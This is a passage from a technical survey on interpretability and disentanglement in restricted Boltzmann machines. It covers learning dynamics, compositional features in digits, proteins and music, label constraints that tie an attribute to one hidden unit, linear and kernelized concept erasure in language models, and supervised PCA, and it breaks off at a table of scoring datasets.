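Suppose an RBM has four pixels and two Gaussian hidden units, with g = 0. One unit has a weight of 1 to each of the first two pixels, and the other has the same weight to each of the last two, so each unit seems to stand for a pair of pixels. Rotating the weights by 45 degrees gives one unit a weight of 0.71 to each of the four pixels, and the other 0.71 to each of the first pair and −0.71 to each of the last. The original and rotated machines assign the same probability to every image, so no amount of data could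 favour one over the other. For example, both make the image with all four pixels lit 7.4 times as probable as the image with only the first pair lit. Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson (2019), in *Learning Compositional Representations of Interacting Systems with Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, conclude that one cannot interpret the weights of Gaussian units separately from each other.

With binary units, summing over h = 0 and h = 1 gives a different formula:

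P(v) ∝ exp(gᵀv) Πⱼ (1 + exp(θⱼ + Iⱼ(v))).

This is not a function of WWᵀ. With θ = 0, the original weights make the fully lit image 4.2 times as probable as the half-lit one, but the rotated weights make it only 1.4 times as probable, so the data can now favour one set of axes. Rectified units also break the symmetry. Their values cannot be negative, and a unit's most likely value stays at zero until the input passes a threshold, then rises linearly with the input.

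An RBM's preferred axes need not be the true factors. Tubiana and colleagues point out that, with nonlinear units, the data term of the RBM gradient has the same form as an update in FastICA, a common ICA algorithm. Both push the weights towards directions along which the data are not normally distributed. But unlike ICA, an RBM does not assume that the features are independent.

### Pairs of pixels and larger groups

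The exponent vᵀWWᵀv contains only products of two pixels, so Gaussian units can model only pairwise interactions. Other units add interactions among three or more pixels, which make a group of pixels more or less likely to be on together than the pairwise interactions alone would. Di Sarra and colleagues report that only Gaussian units are guaranteed to produce none of these higher-order interactions, and that no choice of weights lets a nonlinear RBM express every interaction up to some order and none above it.

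*Activation Functions, Statistics and Learning of Higher-Order Interactions in Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (di Sarra and Roudi, 2026) calculates how strong these interactions are when the weights are random and normally distributed. Strong higher-order interactions were rare and hard to learn with binary and rectified units. The exception was the exponential unit, which takes the values 0, 1, 2 and so on, with an average that grows exponentially with the input. With exponential units, each pixel added to the group multiplies the average interaction by the mean of eʷ − 1, where w is a weight. This factor is 0.65 if all the weights are 0.5, so the interactions shrink as the group grows, but it is 1.72 if they are all 1, so the interactions grow.

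Pairwise structure alone does not determine the axes of the hidden space, which limits what single units can mean. An RBM with binary or rectified units has preferred axes in principle, but that preference may be weak if its higher-order interactions are weak.

### Early training follows the principal components

Decelle, Fissore and Furtlehner (2017), in *Spectral Dynamics of Learning Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, tracked how the weights change during training. They split the weight matrix into modes,

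W = Σₖ sₖuₖrₖᵀ,

where uₖ is a pattern over the visible units, rₖ is a pattern over the hidden units, and sₖ is the strength of the link between them. The weights are small at first, and the machine then behaves almost linearly. In this regime the visible patterns uₖ rotate until they coincide with the principal components of the data. If c is the variance of the data along uₖ, the strength changes at the rate

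dsₖ/dt = sₖ(c − 1/(1 − sₖ²)).

The visible units here are −1 or 1, so an independent unit with no bias has variance 1. A mode grows only if c is above 1, and it stops growing at sₖ² = 1 − 1/c. For example, a component with variance 4 initially grows at the rate 3sₖ and ends with a strength of 0.87. One with variance 1.25 initially grows twelve times more slowly and ends at 0.45, and one with variance 0.9 shrinks to zero. The machine learns the principal components roughly in order of variance and drops those with variance below 1. Karakida, Okada and Amari had earlier studied this kind of selection in similar linear Boltzmann machines.

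The equations align the visible patterns with the data, but in the linear regime any rotation of the hidden units gives an equally likely model. The weights of hidden unit j are the sum of the patterns uₖ, each multiplied by sₖ and by the jth entry of rₖ. A single unit can therefore mix several principal components, even when the machine as a whole has learned exactly what PCA would find.

A linear RBM can represent only a distribution with a single peak, so it models clustered data poorly. As the weights grow, the modes begin to interact and the machine departs from PCA. Decelle and colleagues describe the trained weight matrix as a few strong modes that stand out from a mass of weak ones resembling random noise. *Thermodynamics of Restricted Boltzmann Machines and related learning dynamics* (2018) uses the same division to follow learning in both the linear and nonlinear regimes. The strong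 modes are patterns over many hidden units, so we learn little from the analysis about what any one unit represents.

### Prototypes and parts

Researchers who look at single units distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Hidden units active for one data point | What a unit's weights show |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | About one, strongly | A whole typical example |
| Intricate | Very many, weakly | Nothing simple |
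| Compositional | Several, strongly; most of the rest silent or weak | A part that recurs in many examples |

An active unit makes the pixels in its pattern more likely to light up, which raises its own input. Units with overlapping patterns also inhibit each other, because a pixel cannot be more than fully on and their combined effect is therefore less than the sum of their separate contributions. If self-excitation and mutual inhibition are both strong, one unit suppresses the others and the machine stores prototypes. If inhibition dominates, all units stay weakly active, which gives the intricate regime. Several units can be strongly active at once only if their patterns barely overlap.

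Sparse weights, most of which are close to zero, limit how much the hidden units overlap. On images of 784 pixels, two units that each connect to a random tenth of the pixels have about 78 connections each but share only about eight pixels. A threshold also keeps hidden units inactive when they receive only weak, accidental input.

Tubiana and Monasson (2016), in *Emergence of Compositional Representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, showed that machines with random weights enter a compositional regime when they combine sparse weights, rectified units with a suitable threshold, suitable constants on the visible units and sufficiently large non-zero weights. In this regime, the number of strongly active units is inversely proportional to the fraction of non-zero weights, so halving that fraction doubles the number of parts in each example.

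They also trained an RBM with 400 rectified units on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The weights of typical units looked like short pen strokes. When the RBM generated a digit, about 240 units were silent and about 20 were strongly active. The fraction of sizeable weights fell to about 0.1 during training, although the objective had no term favoring sparsity. In other RBMs trained with a penalty to control sparsity, the number of active units followed the predicted relation well.

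The machine trained on MNIST can swap the parts of a digit one at a time. As it kept sampling, its digits changed gradually and sometimes passed through a well-drawn but ambiguous shape before becoming another digit. A machine that stores prototypes would have to jump from one stored example to another.

A reusable part, such as a stroke, is not a factor of variation. Slanting a digit or thickening the pen changes nearly every stroke, so a code made of strokes spreads slant and thickness over many units. The digit's identity also depends on the combination of strokes. Compositional units can therefore be easy to describe individually and still entangle the properties that a person would list.

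### Lattice proteins: a test with a known answer

Tubiana and colleagues used simulated proteins because they knew every interaction in them, whereas nobody has a definitive list of the strokes in a handwritten digit. A lattice protein is a chain of 27 amino acids that folds to fill a 3 × 3 × 3 cube. There are 103,406 possible folds. Amino acids attract or repel each other when they are neighbours in the cube but not in the chain, and each fold has 28 such contacts. The researchers generated 36,000 sequences that almost always adopt one chosen fold, then trained an RBM with 100 hidden units on the sequences alone.

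The hidden units were double rectified, meaning they could take positive and negative values, with a separate threshold and slope for each. A penalty on the weights encouraged sparsity. One unit had large weights mainly at sites 3 and 26, which touch in the fold, and its input was strongly positive or negative when the two sites carried opposite charges. Another detected a bond between two cysteines, present in about a third of the sequences. A third linked two distant sites, 1 and 26, that often carry the same charge. These sites would be neighbours in a competing fold, and equal charges make the protein less likely to adopt that fold.

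To go beyond selected examples, Tubiana and colleagues counted all features that focused on two or three sites and checked whether those sites touch in the fold. They did the same for other methods with sparse weights:

| Method | Two-site features that match | Three-site features that match |
|---|---|---|
| RBM | 47 of 49 | 16 of 18 |
| Sparse PCA | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 |
| Sparse autoencoder trained on noisy inputs | 20 of 29 | 7 of 19 |
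| Sparse VAE, linear encoder | 8 of 8 | 5 of 6 |
| Sparse VAE, nonlinear encoder | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 |

Only about 8 per cent of all pairs of sites touch, so chance cannot account for the RBM's result. The variational autoencoders were about as accurate as the RBM but found far fewer features, because only about 20 of their latent features kept any connection to the sequence.

Ordinary PCA did worse because it forces its features to be uncorrelated, and the same problem applies to every method with that constraint. Two of the RBM's units described charge patterns that usually, but not always, occur together, so their activity was strongly correlated. PCA cannot represent such patterns as two features, and its first component was roughly their sum. The RBM could keep them separate because it does not require uncorrelated features.

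The test shows that most of these units each follow a single contact, but some contacts must have more than one unit, because there are 47 matching units and only 28 contacts. The contact between sites 3 and 26, for instance, had one unit for opposite charges and another that distinguished charged from water-repelling amino acids.

The result also depended on the sparsity penalty. Without it, the weights were dense and the representation was complicated. As the penalty increased, the likelihood of held-out sequences fell only slightly at first, then dropped sharply once the units could no longer cover all the important interactions. Many machines therefore fit the data almost equally well, and the penalty selects one whose units correspond to contacts. Tubiana and colleagues argue that the small initial drop reflects a property of the data, since sparse weights fit much worse when the data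 cluster around prototypes.

The features also depended on the number of hidden units. With one unit, the machine's weights closely resembled the first principal component. With more units, each covered fewer sites, until at around 100 units the features could not become any smaller. Further units mostly duplicated existing ones.

### Natural protein families

Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson also applied the method to real proteins in *Learning protein constitutive motifs from sequence data* (2019). They trained RBMs on 20 protein families, each a set of related sequences from many organisms, and compared selected units with published structures and laboratory results.

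The Kunitz domain is a short protein segment that blocks certain protein-cutting enzymes. An RBM with 100 hidden units was trained on 8,062 versions of it. One unit detected whether a bond connects sites 11 and 35, which touch in the known structure. Another responded to the loop that binds to the enzyme. Several Kunitz domains known to block the enzyme trypsin gave this unit a large positive input, while domains known not to block trypsin gave it a negative input or almost none. In published experiments, mutations at these sites weakened or created the blocking ability, consistent with the unit's weights. A third unit detected a group of closely related sequences, which reflects shared ancestry rather than a structural or functional part.

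WW domains bind to other proteins and are classed into four types by what they bind. The inputs to two hidden units together sorted the sequences into three clusters. These matched the types measured in the laboratory, except that types II and III, which biologists also find hard to tell apart, shared a cluster. Mutation experiments on one well-studied WW domain provided a more specific check. Two kinds of mutation that weakened binding to type I targets raised the input to the relevant unit, one that strengthened binding lowered it, and one that had no effect on binding left it unchanged.

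For Hsp70, a much longer protein that helps others fold, the RBM had 200 hidden units and was trained on 32,170 sequences. One unit tracked the length of a loop that affects which helper proteins Hsp70 works with. Another covered sites at the boundary between two parts of the protein, and its input separated Hsp70 from a related group that lacks the usual coupling between those parts.

These checks are good evidence that some units capture real biology, because the RBM had no access to the structures or experiments. They do not give a success rate, because the five Kunitz units shown in detail were chosen from 100 for their large and sparse weights, the shape of their input distributions, their variety and their agreement with the literature. The count of contacts in lattice proteins is stronger evidence of the success rate, because it covered every feature that met a fixed criterion.

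Tubiana and colleagues also combined all the units to predict which sites touch. The predictions were about as good with Gaussian units as with double rectified ones, and stronger sparsity penalties made the predictions worse. A single Gaussian unit has no fixed meaning because the units can be rotated, so an RBM can evidently capture a protein's structure even when its units can't be interpreted individually.

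Compositional RBMs have also learned localised features from other biological data. Di Sarra and colleagues describe a study by van der Plas and others of brain activity in larval zebrafish, in which the hidden units identified about 200 groups of neurons, each confined to a particular region and relevant to the brain's function.

### Labels spread over many units

The protein studies start from a unit and look for a property that it matches. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues went in the other direction, starting from a property and looking for its unit. They trained RBMs with 200 to 400 binary hidden units on four datasets, without labels, and then chose one label for each:

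- whether a person in a celebrity photograph is smiling;
- whether most of the tiny magnets in a simulated grid, known as the Ising model, point up or down;
- whether a handwritten digit is 0 or 1;
- whether a protein sequence from a family called the KH domain comes from a bacterium or from a eukaryote, the group that includes animals and plants.

The RBMs captured information about the label, since simple classifiers recovered it from the inputs to the hidden units with an area under the curve (AUC) above 0.9 in all four cases. The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

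The researchers calculated the correlation between the label and the input to each unit. The correlations were low for the KH domain. Some units had higher correlations for the magnets and digits, but setting only the most correlated units was not enough to determine the label of a generated example. The researchers concluded that standard training fails to disentangle labels, and they developed constraints that concentrate a label in a few units.

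A classifier can be accurate even when each unit it uses is only weakly correlated with the label. Suppose the label is −1 or 1, and each input equals 0.2 times the label plus independent normal noise with standard deviation 1. A single input has a correlation of about 0.2 with the label and an AUC of 0.61. The average of 25 inputs has an AUC of 0.92, because averaging cancels most of the noise.

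This finding is compatible with the protein results. A unit that responds to one contact is modular, meaning that it holds at most one factor, whereas the label test measures compactness, meaning that a single feature holds the factor. A code made of parts can easily be modular without being compact. For example, the majority direction of a grid of magnets depends on every magnet, so no unit that covers only a small patch can hold it alone. One study also used binary units and the other double rectified units, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the kind of label.

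### Units trained on music

In *Encoding of musical structures in hidden units of restricted Boltzmann machines*, Kobayashi and Watanabe (2025) asked whether music has a counterpart to the pen strokes found in digits. They converted 56 files of keyboard music by Bach into black-and-white images, with time on the horizontal axis and pitch on the vertical axis. Each image covered two measures and had 13,824 pixels. The RBM had 2,048 binary hidden units and no sparsity penalty.

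To see what each unit represents, they switched it on with all the others off and calculated how much this changed the probability of each pixel. For unit j and pixel i, the change is σ(gᵢ + wᵢⱼ) − σ(gᵢ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The resulting patterns contained groups of pitches lasting about a sixteenth note, but no recognisable chords and hardly any melodic phrases.

Music generated by the same RBM did contain chords, including E major and B major. Kobayashi and Watanabe suggest that combinations of units may encode chords, which a test of one unit at a time would miss. But the generated music is weaker evidence than it appears, because it came from a modified sampling procedure that turns on the most probable pixels and increases their number step by step. They used this procedure because ordinary Gibbs sampling produced noise or a few sparse lines. Since those ordinary samples were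 poor, a better-trained machine might also have learned different units.

A second experiment tested transposition, which shifts every note by the same interval and leaves the melody recognisable. Kobayashi and Watanabe shifted two pieces by a semitone and compared the hidden units' responses, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical patterns. Each piece scored 0.22 to 0.23 with its own shifted version and 0.24 to 0.25 with the shifted version of the other piece. These differences are small, but the raw images showed the same order, scoring 0.05 to 0.06 with their own shifted versions and 0.10 to 0.11 with the other piece's. PCA of the images produced similar groupings. The hidden units seem to have responded to overlapping notes rather than to the melody. The training data contained every passage at 12 different pitch levels, so transposition was a built-in factor of variation, but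 the comparison gave no sign that the RBM had separated it from the melody.

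## Can labels tie one attribute to one feature?

Unlabelled data cannot determine the true factors, and an ordinary RBM spreads an attribute such as smiling over many hidden units. Labels supply some of the missing information. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues use labels to restrict an RBM's weights during training, so that one hidden unit controls a chosen attribute.

### The linear and quadratic constraints

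Suppose every image v has a label u, which is 1 if the person wears glasses and 0 otherwise. The covariance between pixel i and the label is

qᵢ = ⟨uvᵢ⟩ − ⟨u⟩⟨vᵢ⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for averages over the labelled images. If a fraction p of the images have label 1, the vector q equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the average image with glasses and the average image without. It therefore points from the centre of one class towards the centre of the other.

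The input to hidden unit j is a weighted sum of the pixels, so its covariance with the label is Σᵢ qᵢwᵢⱼ. The linear constraint requires

Σᵢ qᵢwᵢⱼ = 0,

so the unit's weights must be orthogonal to q. Its average input is then the same for both classes. To enforce this, the training algorithm replaces each weight vector w by w − q(q·w)/(q·q) after every gradient step. With q = (1, 1, 0) and w = (2, 0, 1), for example, the corrected weights are (1, −1, 1). Brightening the first two pixels by the same amount no longer affects the input.

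Under this constraint, no linear classifier that uses the hidden inputs can do better than guessing. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023), a paper on language models, gives a short proof. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the inputs, which has the same mean in both classes. The usual loss functions are convex, so the average loss within a class is at least the loss at the class mean. Because the two means are equal, a classifier that gives every image the same answer does at least as well.

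"Guessing" here refers to the loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative, as measured by AUC, when the means are equal. Suppose an input is always 0 for images without glasses, while for images with glasses it is −1 in nine cases out of ten and 9 in the tenth. Both means are 0, but ranking the images from low input to high gives an AUC of 0.9.

The spread of the inputs can also reveal the label. If an input is −1 or 1 without glasses and −3 or 3 with them, the means are equal, but the squared input separates the classes perfectly. The quadratic constraint prevents this by requiring, for all hidden units a and b,

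Σᵢₖ Qᵢₖwᵢₐwₖᵦ = 0, with Qᵢₖ = ⟨uvᵢvₖ⟩ − ⟨u⟩⟨vᵢvₖ⟩.

Together, the two constraints give the inputs the same means and covariances in both classes, so classifiers that use products of two inputs cannot tell the classes apart. No simple projection enforces the quadratic constraint, so training adds a large penalty for violating it.

Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues also examined when all information about a label can be removed. The linear constraint alone is enough if the data are normally distributed and the label depends on a single weighted sum of the pixels. But if the data are normally distributed with equal spread in every direction, and the label records whether a point lies within a certain distance of the centre, every weighted sum of the pixels carries some information about the label. Removing all of it would then require setting all the RBM's weights to zero, and an RBM with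 zero weights can only model the pixels as independent.

### Releasing one unit

Applying the constraints to every hidden unit gives a machine that models the data but blurs the attribute. Exempting one unit allows only that unit's input to correlate with the label. In the experiments, the exempt unit learned weights roughly proportional to q. The researchers generated images with or without the attribute by fixing this unit at 1 or 0 and drawing all the other units by Gibbs sampling.

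They trained larger machines, with 5,000 hidden units, on celebrity photographs reduced to black-and-white images of 64 by 64 pixels. With all units constrained, the faces were ambiguous. Eyes looked closed or darkened when the label was glasses, and mouths hung slightly open when it was smiling. With one unit released, flipping it during sampling added or removed the glasses or the smile, and most of the face stayed the same just after the flip. The evidence that the rest of the face is preserved is a set of example images, with no measurement. Gibbs sampling also keeps redrawing the other units, so a face drifts over time even without a flip.

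An ordinary RBM trained on the digits 0 and 1 very rarely moved from one digit to the other. In the RBM with a released unit, flipping that unit produced the other digit after a short transition. To check the quality of the generated digits, the researchers trained one RBM only on zeros and another only on ones. Under these RBMs, the generated digits had likelihoods comparable to those of real digits. For the digits 0 to 3, the researchers released three units, one each for 1, 2 and 3, and switching all three off produced a 0.

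In the Ising model, all grid positions are equivalent, so q has equal entries and the linear constraint makes each unit's weights sum to zero. The fully constrained machine generated grids with no majority direction at any temperature, but their heat capacity, which reflects fluctuations in energy, still peaked near the temperature where magnetisation normally sets in. When one unit was released from the constraint, the machine reproduced the magnetisation and the heat capacity. The released unit set the majority direction, and the others captured patterns among neighbouring magnets. In an ordinary RBM, flipping the unit most correlated with the majority direction does not change it. This is good evidence that the constraint, rather than the choice of a suitable unit, makes it possible to control the majority direction.

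For the KH domain, flipping the released unit switched the generated sequences between bacterial and eukaryotic, and their amino-acid frequencies closely matched those of the corresponding real sequences. After a flip, the class predicted by a classifier changed faster than the sequence's likelihood stabilized, which suggests that other features changed more slowly. In AlphaFold's predicted structures, sequences from the fully constrained machine also kept the family's overall shape.

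### What the constraints cost

A constrained machine can never have a higher likelihood than the best unconstrained one of the same size. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues estimated the drop in log-likelihood, as a percentage of the unconstrained machine's, for three datasets but not for the faces.

| Data and label | All units constrained | One unit released |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0 or 1 | 30% | 10% |
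| Ising model, majority direction | 40% | about 0% |
| KH domain, bacterial or eukaryotic | 6% | 3% |

Erasing the label harms the model most when the data depend strongly on the label. In the Ising model at high temperature, where the majority direction is mostly due to chance, erasing it did little harm. The 40 per cent figure is for a temperature close to the transition.

The researchers describe the loss in log-likelihood from disentangling as small, but percentages of a log-likelihood can be misleading. For the digits, the loss is 0.005 per pixel, or about 3.9 for an image of 784 pixels. The machine with a released unit therefore assigns real digits, in geometric mean, about one fiftieth of the probability that the ordinary machine assigns them. For the Ising model, the released unit recovers nearly all of the loss.

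A simplified model explains the difference. If all hidden units except the released one are Gaussian, training reduces to an eigenvalue problem for the covariance of the data after the two classes are shifted to have the same mean. With the data suitably scaled, a component with variance λ above 1 adds ½(λ − 1 − log λ) to the log-likelihood, so components with variances 4 and 2 add 0.81 and 0.15. The constraint prevents the Gaussian units from capturing variance along the direction q. Disentangling therefore lowers the log-likelihood by 0.81 if q lies along the first component and by 0.15 if it lies along the second. If the variance along q within the classes is no more than 1, disentangling doesn't lower the log-likelihood.

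The released unit accounts for the difference between the classes, so the model's poorer fit comes from variation along q within each class. For example, thick and thin glasses may differ along nearly the same direction as glasses and no glasses. A single on-off unit cannot represent both differences, and the constrained units cannot represent variation along q.

### How many labels it takes

The method needs labels only to estimate q, and the rest of the training can use unlabelled data. This was useful for the KH domain, where only about a tenth of the sequences had reliable labels.

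With B labelled examples of each class, the cosine of the angle between the estimated q and the true one is approximately

1/√(1 + r/B),

where r is the variance within the two classes, summed over all pixels, divided by the squared distance between the class means. For the digits 0 and 1, the measured cosine never fell below about 0.6. If one example of each digit gives 0.6, the formula predicts 0.92 for ten of each and 0.99 for a hundred. Even with an estimate from very few labels, the released unit still influenced which digit appeared, although the images were noisier. RBMs that saw only the few labelled images of a single digit overfitted badly.

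Zeros and ones are an easy case because their average images differ a lot. An attribute that barely changes the average image has a larger r. With r = 100, reaching a cosine of 0.9 would take about 430 examples of each class.

### What the released unit leaves out

The constrained units still hold information about the label. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues trained neural networks of various widths to predict the digit from the inputs of fully constrained machines. Under the linear constraint, a linear classifier failed, but wide enough networks recovered almost all of the one bit needed to distinguish two equally common digits. Under the quadratic constraint, simple classifiers failed, and wider networks recovered some information, but well under one bit. The released unit controls the attribute, but the code is compact only if the label is read with simple classifiers.

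The released unit also stores a prototype. Its weights follow the difference between two average images, so a smile unit holds one standard smile instead of parts that could combine into many different smiles. The researchers acknowledge that prototypes are widely thought to be poorer representations than compositional ones, but they reply that the many constrained units still combine to supply the other details.

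A prototype contains everything that differs on average between the classes. If the people with glasses in a dataset are older than those without, q includes signs of age, and flipping the unit may add wrinkles as well as glasses. The constraint also stops the other units from responding to age along that direction.

### Erasing concepts from language models

Research on language models arrived at the same linear condition. These models represent words and texts as long vectors, and concept erasure edits the vectors to remove one property, such as gender, while changing the rest as little as possible. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes RLACE, a method from 2022, as an adversarial game between a linear predictor trained to recover the concept and a projection trained to prevent this.

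Belrose and colleagues showed that the linear problem does not need a game. Linear classifiers fail if and only if every class has the same mean vector, and a formula gives the smallest edit that achieves this. For a concept with two values, it replaces each vector x by

x − q · qᵀC⁻¹(x − μ)/(qᵀC⁻¹q),

where μ is the mean and C the covariance matrix of the vectors. Suppose x has two coordinates with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the concept affects only the first. An orthogonal projection would set the first coordinate to 0, a mean squared change of 1. The formula instead replaces it by 0.8 times the second coordinate, a change of only 0.36. The edited vector contains no more information than the projected one, since the second coordinate determines it. But the later layers of a finished language model expect vectors like the original ones, so a smaller edit does less damage.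 An RBM can adapt to the constraint while it trains.

Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech from every layer of several language models. The prediction loss of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing a random subspace of the same size left the loss at 0.69, so the increase came from the particular information removed. Another linear method raised the loss to 3.24, which would have exaggerated how much the model relies on parts of speech. The RBM study lacks a comparable control, such as training with weights orthogonal to a random direction.

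Another experiment used a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies. Its rate of correct predictions differed between men and women by an average of 0.198 across professions. Linear erasure of gender reduced this gap to 0.084 and accuracy from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. Retraining the classifier on the edited vectors brought the gap back up to 0.158, so the erasure had not removed the gender differences that matter for predicting professions.

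In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried to erase more by moving the adversarial game to the feature space of a kernel. They removed gender from word vectors there and trained a neural network to produce approximate pre-images, which are ordinary word vectors without the concept. Before erasure, classifiers predicted whether a word was male-biased or female-biased with over 99 per cent accuracy. After erasure, the average accuracy of classifiers that used the same kernel and settings as the erasure fell to 59 per cent for polynomial kernels and 69 per cent for Gaussian ones.

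The erasure did not protect against other classifiers. A polynomial kernel with different settings recovered gender with 98 per cent accuracy, and a neural network with one hidden layer reached 97 per cent whichever kernel the researchers had used for erasure. This matches the RBM results, where each constraint blocks a specific class of classifiers but wider networks still recover the label. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that completely erasing a nonlinearly encoded concept remains an open problem.

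Later methods change what the edit preserves or how much it removes. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, SPLINCE satisfies the same linear condition but also preserves the covariance between the vectors and a task label, such as profession. Distributional methods are designed to make the vectors fully independent of the concept, a much stronger requirement than equal means.

### Boltzmann machines with a group of units for each factor

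Reed, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Learning to Disentangle Factors of Variation with Manifold Interaction*, had earlier given each factor a whole group of hidden units. Their disentangling Boltzmann machine has, for example, a group m for pose and a group h for identity. The energy contains the usual terms that link the pixels to each group, plus the three-way term

−Σᵢⱼₖ Wᵢⱼₖvᵢmⱼhₖ.

The effect of identity on a pixel can then depend on the pose. The model builds W from three smaller matrices to save parameters. However, the two groups are no longer independent for a given image, so the model has to estimate them together by repeated updates.

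Desjardins, Courville and Bengio (2012) had already added higher-order interactions to a spike-and-slab RBM, in which each hidden unit combines an on–off variable with a real number. Reed and colleagues say their motivation is similar, but they use a different energy function and new training strategies.

They first tested the idea on handwritten digits, half of them with black and white swapped. One hidden unit represented the swap and 1,000 others represented the digit's appearance. A linear classifier using the appearance units misidentified 1.84 per cent of the digits, compared with 5.18 per cent for an ordinary RBM with 1,000 units and 2.22 per cent for one with 4,000. A classifier using the appearance units to detect the swap was right 50.8 per cent of the time, about what chance would give. An ordinary RBM needs separate features for the two versions of each stroke, but multiplication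 lets the same features serve both.

But the architecture alone was not enough for faces. Reed and colleagues report that training on images without further guidance generally failed to separate the factors well. They therefore tried three kinds of supervision:

- Extra label units connect only to the group for the labelled factor.
- For two images of the same person, the model "clamps" the identity units, so that both images share one set of values while their pose units can differ.
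- A distance objective pulls the codes of matching images together and pushes the codes of non-matching images at least a certain distance apart.

Clamping requires only knowing that two images show the same person, not the person's name. The table shows what the identity units contained after training on Multi-PIE, a collection of faces in 15 poses. Verification, which is deciding whether two images show the same person, is scored by AUC.

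| Training | Pose accuracy from identity units | Verification from identity units |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | 95.8% | 0.640 |
| Pose labels | 86.6% | 0.656 |
| Clamped identity | 57.4% | 0.922 |
| Pose labels and clamped identity | 49.1% | 0.934 |
| Distance objective for both groups | 8.7% | 0.975 |

Without supervision, the identity units recognised pose much better than identity. With the distance objective, their pose accuracy was close to the 6.7 per cent expected from guessing among 15 equally common poses. The pose units still predicted pose with 98.2 per cent accuracy, and their verification score was near chance.

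The separation was less complete for facial expressions. On the Toronto Face Database, which has seven emotion labels, the identity units still predicted emotion with 43 per cent accuracy after training with the distance objective. These tests used a linear classifier for pose and emotion and a simple similarity score for identity. A more flexible classifier might recover more information from the units, as it did in the constrained RBM.

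The three-way term mattered more as the images became more varied. When only pose varied alongside identity, verification scored 0.975 with the term and 0.971 without it, so most of the separation came from supervision rather than from the term. When face position and lighting also varied, the scores were 0.822 with the term and 0.773 without it.

### Supervised PCA with a dependence penalty

Su, Knowles and Rabadan (2024), in *Disentangling Interpretable Factors with Supervised Independent Subspace Principal Component Analysis*, brought labels to PCA. Their method, sisPCA, finds a separate subspace for each named attribute and penalises dependence between the subspaces. It measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which asks whether points that are similar in one respect also tend to be similar in another. For n data points with centred kernel matrices K′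 and L′, one for each respect,

HSIC = Tr(K′L′)/(n − 1)².

The choice of kernel determines what kind of dependence HSIC detects. Suppose the points are x = −1, 0 and 1, with y = x². With linear kernels, HSIC is the squared covariance of x and y, which is zero. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two values, HSIC is 0.031, so it detects the nonlinear relation. If the Gaussian HSIC is zero for the full distribution, rather than just a small sample, the variables are independent.

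The data form a matrix X with one row per data point, and the features for attribute j are Zⱼ = XUⱼ, where the columns of Uⱼ are orthonormal. Training maximises

Σⱼ HSIC(Zⱼ, Yⱼ) − λ Σᵢ﹤ⱼ HSIC(Zᵢ, Zⱼ),

where Yⱼ holds the values of attribute j and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first sum alone gives an older method called supervised PCA. With linear kernels for the features, the algorithm can update one subspace at a time by solving an eigenvalue problem. Despite the kernels, sisPCA is not a form of kernel PCA, because its features are weighted sums of the original measurements. Su and colleagues outline a version with a nonlinear feature map but leave its implementation to later work.

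They applied sisPCA to 569 breast tumour samples, using cell-nucleus size as one attribute and symmetry as the other. They withheld the diagnosis from the model and used it as a test. The silhouette score measures how well groups separate. Its maximum is 1, and values around 0 mean the groups overlap. With supervised PCA, benign and malignant samples separated in both subspaces, with scores of 0.470 for size and 0.408 for symmetry. With sisPCA, the scores were 0.516 for size and 0.034 for symmetry. The symmetry subspace of supervised PCA was apparently predictive because it also contained information about size. The original measurements support this, since size alone scored 0.457 and symmetry alone 0.092.

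A second application separated age from cancer type in chemical marks on the DNA of 9,725 tumours. Adding the penalty (λ = 1) lowered the strongest correlation between the cancer features and age from 0.233 to 0.103, while the separation of cancer types stayed about the same. A stronger penalty (λ = 10) made both slightly worse. Age and cancer are biologically linked, so removing every trace of one also removes information about the other.

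On 19,053 mouse liver cells, some infected with malaria parasites, the infection subspace separated infected from uninfected cells with a score of 0.235. A variational autoencoder with a similar penalty scored −0.015, but a version adapted to this type of data reached 0.233. This shows that a linear method can be competitive, but not that it is generally better.

Like the linear constraint on the RBM, the linear penalty removes covariance but can leave nonlinear dependence. In the DNA study, the Gaussian HSIC between the subspaces also fell, from 0.0065 to 0.0007, although training did not target it. Training with the Gaussian HSIC instead was slower and prone to local optima. On simulated data with two labelled subspaces and one unlabelled, it did not fully separate the labelled ones, and it reduced the unlabelled one, a ring, to a single dimension.

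### When the attribute is not a factor

These methods can tie a named attribute to a chosen unit, group or subspace, but the attribute need not be a factor of variation. The linear constraint works for any labelling that gives the two classes different average images. For example, faces with glasses or a smile could be labelled 1 and all others 0. The two averages differ, so a released unit can learn to favour one class or the other, although few people would regard "glasses or smiling" as a single factor of variation. Control over the generated images shows that the unit follows the label, but whether the label marks a natural factor depends on the person who chose it.

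Results are more informative when supervision on one property helped to reveal something about another that the training did not directly target. Clamping identity in the face model lowered the identity units' pose accuracy from 95.8 to 57.4 per cent without any pose labels. The tumour subspaces differed in how well they separated a diagnosis that the model never saw.

The remaining features may still be entangled. In the digit machine, the units without a label can mix slant with stroke thickness. Separating all six factors of 3D Shapes this way would require labels or matched pairs for each factor, and Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues used separate machines for glasses and smiling.

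## How is disentanglement scored, and what do the scores show?

Disentanglement scores use labels only to grade features that a model has already learned, whereas the experiments on tying attributes to features used labels during training. Grading requires knowing the value of every factor for every test image, so published scores mostly come from a few image sets built for this purpose. Tonin and colleagues tested Constr-DRKM on dSprites, Cars3D, SmallNORB and a version of dSprites with random noise in the background. Pandey and colleagues tested Stiefel-RKM on the first three sets in this table.

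| Dataset | Images | Factors, with number of values |
|---|---|---|
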